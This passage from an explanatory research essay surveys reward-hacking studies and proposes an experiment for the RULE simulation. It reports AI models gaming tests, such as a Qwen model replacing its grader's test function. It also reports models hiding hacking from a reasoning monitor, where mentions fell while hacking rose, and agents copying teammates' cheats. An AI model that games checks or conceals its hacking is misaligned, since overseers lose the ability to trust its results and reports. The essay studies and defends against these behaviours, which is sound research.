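The hack spread fastest when the model couldn't gain anything from the task, either because it was too hard or already mastered. Another rule banned the letter "v", so using "silver" ruled out a perfect task score. But the ban encouraged the hack, because many other words contain a "v", which made the task harder to improve at. The researchers report no repeated runs, so a small difference such as 47 steps against 51 may mean nothing.

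These results bear on where to look for hacking in RULE. By the time of Bailey's check, the Ents had already learned to survive in the same stable world and may have had little left to gain from ordinary improvement. If so, they were like the model that had mastered its task, which makes the absence of a rise slightly more impressive. But a higher coefficient brings a benefit only after a birth, while a hidden word is rewarded at once.

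A second experiment with a planted hack, from 2025, trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on programming problems. The grader ran a function containing the tests, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the tests in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 200 training steps with this loophole open, it hacked 79 percent of the evaluation problems, compared with almost none after the same training with the loophole closed. The run with the loophole open was the positive control, and the run with it closed showed that training on these problems didn't cause hacking by itself.

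With both controls in place, the researchers could compare remedies. Penalising every hacked answer kept the hacking rate at about zero. Removing hacked answers from training left it at 0.9 percent, and attempts to replace the tests kept increasing. Some answers both solved the problem and replaced the tests, so they still earned a reward.

Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a rate between 40 and 60 percent, so averages can be misleading. When the penalty relied on a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, the hacking rate averaged 15 percent, but only one of the three runs developed substantial hacking. Systems with strong feedback are likely to split between these two outcomes, and three runs are far too few to measure how often each occurs. Even if none of the three had developed substantial hacking, the true share of runs that do could have been as high as 63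 percent.

### Testing for false alarms

A method that rejects anything unusual would prevent most hacking, but it would also prevent useful learning. Opryshko and colleagues therefore tested their method in a third kind of environment, where an unexpected reward is legitimate.

In their simplest example, an agent earns reward by moving a box upwards. There are three versions:

- in the safe version, moving the box is the only source of reward;
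- in the full version, a cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5, and the way to collect it repeatedly is to keep pushing the box down;
- in the "no-hack" version, the same bonus is available, but collecting it doesn't stop the agent from moving the box up.

The agent first learns in the safe version, which gives it estimates of how much reward different actions bring. It then enters one of the others. Whenever a reward differs enough from its estimate, it follows this procedure:

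1. It makes two temporary copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It predicts how much reward each copy's policy would earn, using its present estimates.
3. It keeps the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other, and otherwise discards it.

In the full version, a copy that learns from the bonus starts pushing the box down. This scores badly by the agent's existing estimates, so the agent discards the experience. In the no-hack version, the agent accepted every experience and learned the same policy as an agent trained on the true reward, so the method does not work just by rejecting surprises.

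Opryshko and colleagues ran each test ten times, in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary learners hacked the reward in all seven. Agents using the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a policy frozen after the first stage did much worse, so the method's success didn't come from preventing further learning.

In one grid world, the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method prevented hacking only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked the tomatoes' real state. An agent that predicted the future from what it saw would have approved of stepping into the bucket.

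The accompanying theorem makes this dependence exact. If the agent's estimate of any policy's true return is off by at most ε, it will reject every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With an error of at most 3 points, for example, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 6. But the guarantee covers one decision at a time, so the agent could still accept a long series of small losses. RULE changes coefficients in this gradual way, by about a hundredth at each birth.

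The method can't be applied to RULE unchanged, because it protects the values that the agent learned in the safe version. Ents start with a value for coins that is far too high, and RULE is meant to change it. The three environments are easier to reuse. Bailey's vitamins already resemble the no-hack version, since raising their coefficient is the right response. Bailey's experiments lack a counterpart to the full version, where an agent can gain reward by raising a coefficient without any real benefit.

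### When the warning sign disappears

A test also has to measure something that training can't hide. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the example of a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

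If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen an improvement of more than half, even though hacking increased by a quarter.

The coefficients correspond to the vocabulary in Bailey's check, and they can be just as misleading, though without any concealment. In the coins challenge, the large population's coin coefficient fell by nine tenths, which would suggest that the population had lost interest in coins, yet it collected almost all of them. A test for hacking in RULE should therefore record what the Ents do and how well they breed, as well as their coefficients.

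### A decisive experiment for RULE

A better test would give Ents an otherwise useless action that raises a coefficient. Ents in Bailey's world can already send either of two signals, which would suit this test because they have no built-in meaning and Bailey found no consistent trend in their use. Suppose the program raises a mother's coin coefficient by an extra step at each birth if the mother has sent signal 1 more often than expected for its age. Signal 2 has no effect and serves as a comparison within the same population. If signal 1 becomes more common than signal 2, the Ents have probably learned to raise their own reward. Swapping the signals' roles in half the runs would guard against an accidental preference for one of them.

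In the positive control, the same action would increase reward immediately. Sending signal 1 could raise the sender's own coin coefficient from 0.3 to 1 for the next five seconds, so an Ent that signals just before picking up a coin would get 0.7 more reward. Bailey's learner learned to gain energy by running backwards in circles, so it should be able to learn this too. If it didn't, a negative result from the main test would mean very little.

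A second control would separate the effects of a changing reward from the effects of being able to change it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows the value of altering one thing at a time. In its 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, some conditions changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. Because the cheat was identical, the label accounts for the difference. The results also show that agents would copy a cheat without seeing it approved.

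For RULE, the equivalent is to record the coefficients in one population and replay them in another. Each newborn in the second population would receive the coefficients of the Ent born closest to the same time in the first. Both populations would experience almost the same history of rewards, but only the first could influence it. If signal 1 became common in the first and not in the second, its effect on the coefficients would be the likely cause. Replaying the coefficients also means that daughters no longer inherit them from their mothers, so a third population should inherit coefficients normally but ignore the signals.

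Testing Bailey's idea that the need to survive restrains hacking would require several levels of hardship. Changing the plants' growth rate would be a cleaner way to vary hardship than changing the strength of the light that feeds them, which Bailey kept constant, because Ents also see further in stronger light. If Bailey is right, signal 1 should spread most where food is plentiful and least where Ents can barely feed themselves.

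Finally, tests should switch each process on and off independently. Bailey used only six combinations, because RULE ran only when the policy was learning. The program could run all eight, since it can update coefficients while the policy is frozen, much as it updated the expectations before the main experiments began. The two new combinations would be especially useful because a frozen policy can't learn to exploit anything. If coefficients rose under it, the cause would have to be the ratchet or selection.

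| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Signal 1 spreads only when it affects the coefficients and the policy is learning | Policy learning hijacks the reward update |
| Coefficients rise even with a frozen policy and no evolution of bodies | The ratchet, or selection among lineages with different coefficients |
| Signal 1 spreads when food is plentiful but not when it is scarce | Survival restrains hacking |
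| Signal 1 spreads equally in the replay population | The signal is useful in some other way, or its use has drifted |
| Signal 1 doesn't spread even in the positive control | The test can't detect hacking |

The experiment should also vary the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the Ents look. At 0.99, they would have little reason to send a signal whose benefit comes only after a birth, so a negative result would be unsurprising. A factor of 0.9999 would make the delayed benefit worth pursuing. If the Ents then began to signal, experimenters could give them separate policies and use context swapping to rotate those policies between worlds. This could show whether the Ents were signalling for the sake of their own later rewards.

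Running every condition 59 times would take a lot of computing, and most conditions don't need it. That many runs matter where hacking is expected never to appear, above all in the far-sighted populations with plenty of food, where it should be easiest. If the Ents in the positive control learned to signal and none of 59 of these far-sighted populations did, we could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of this kind of hacking under those conditions was below 5 percent.
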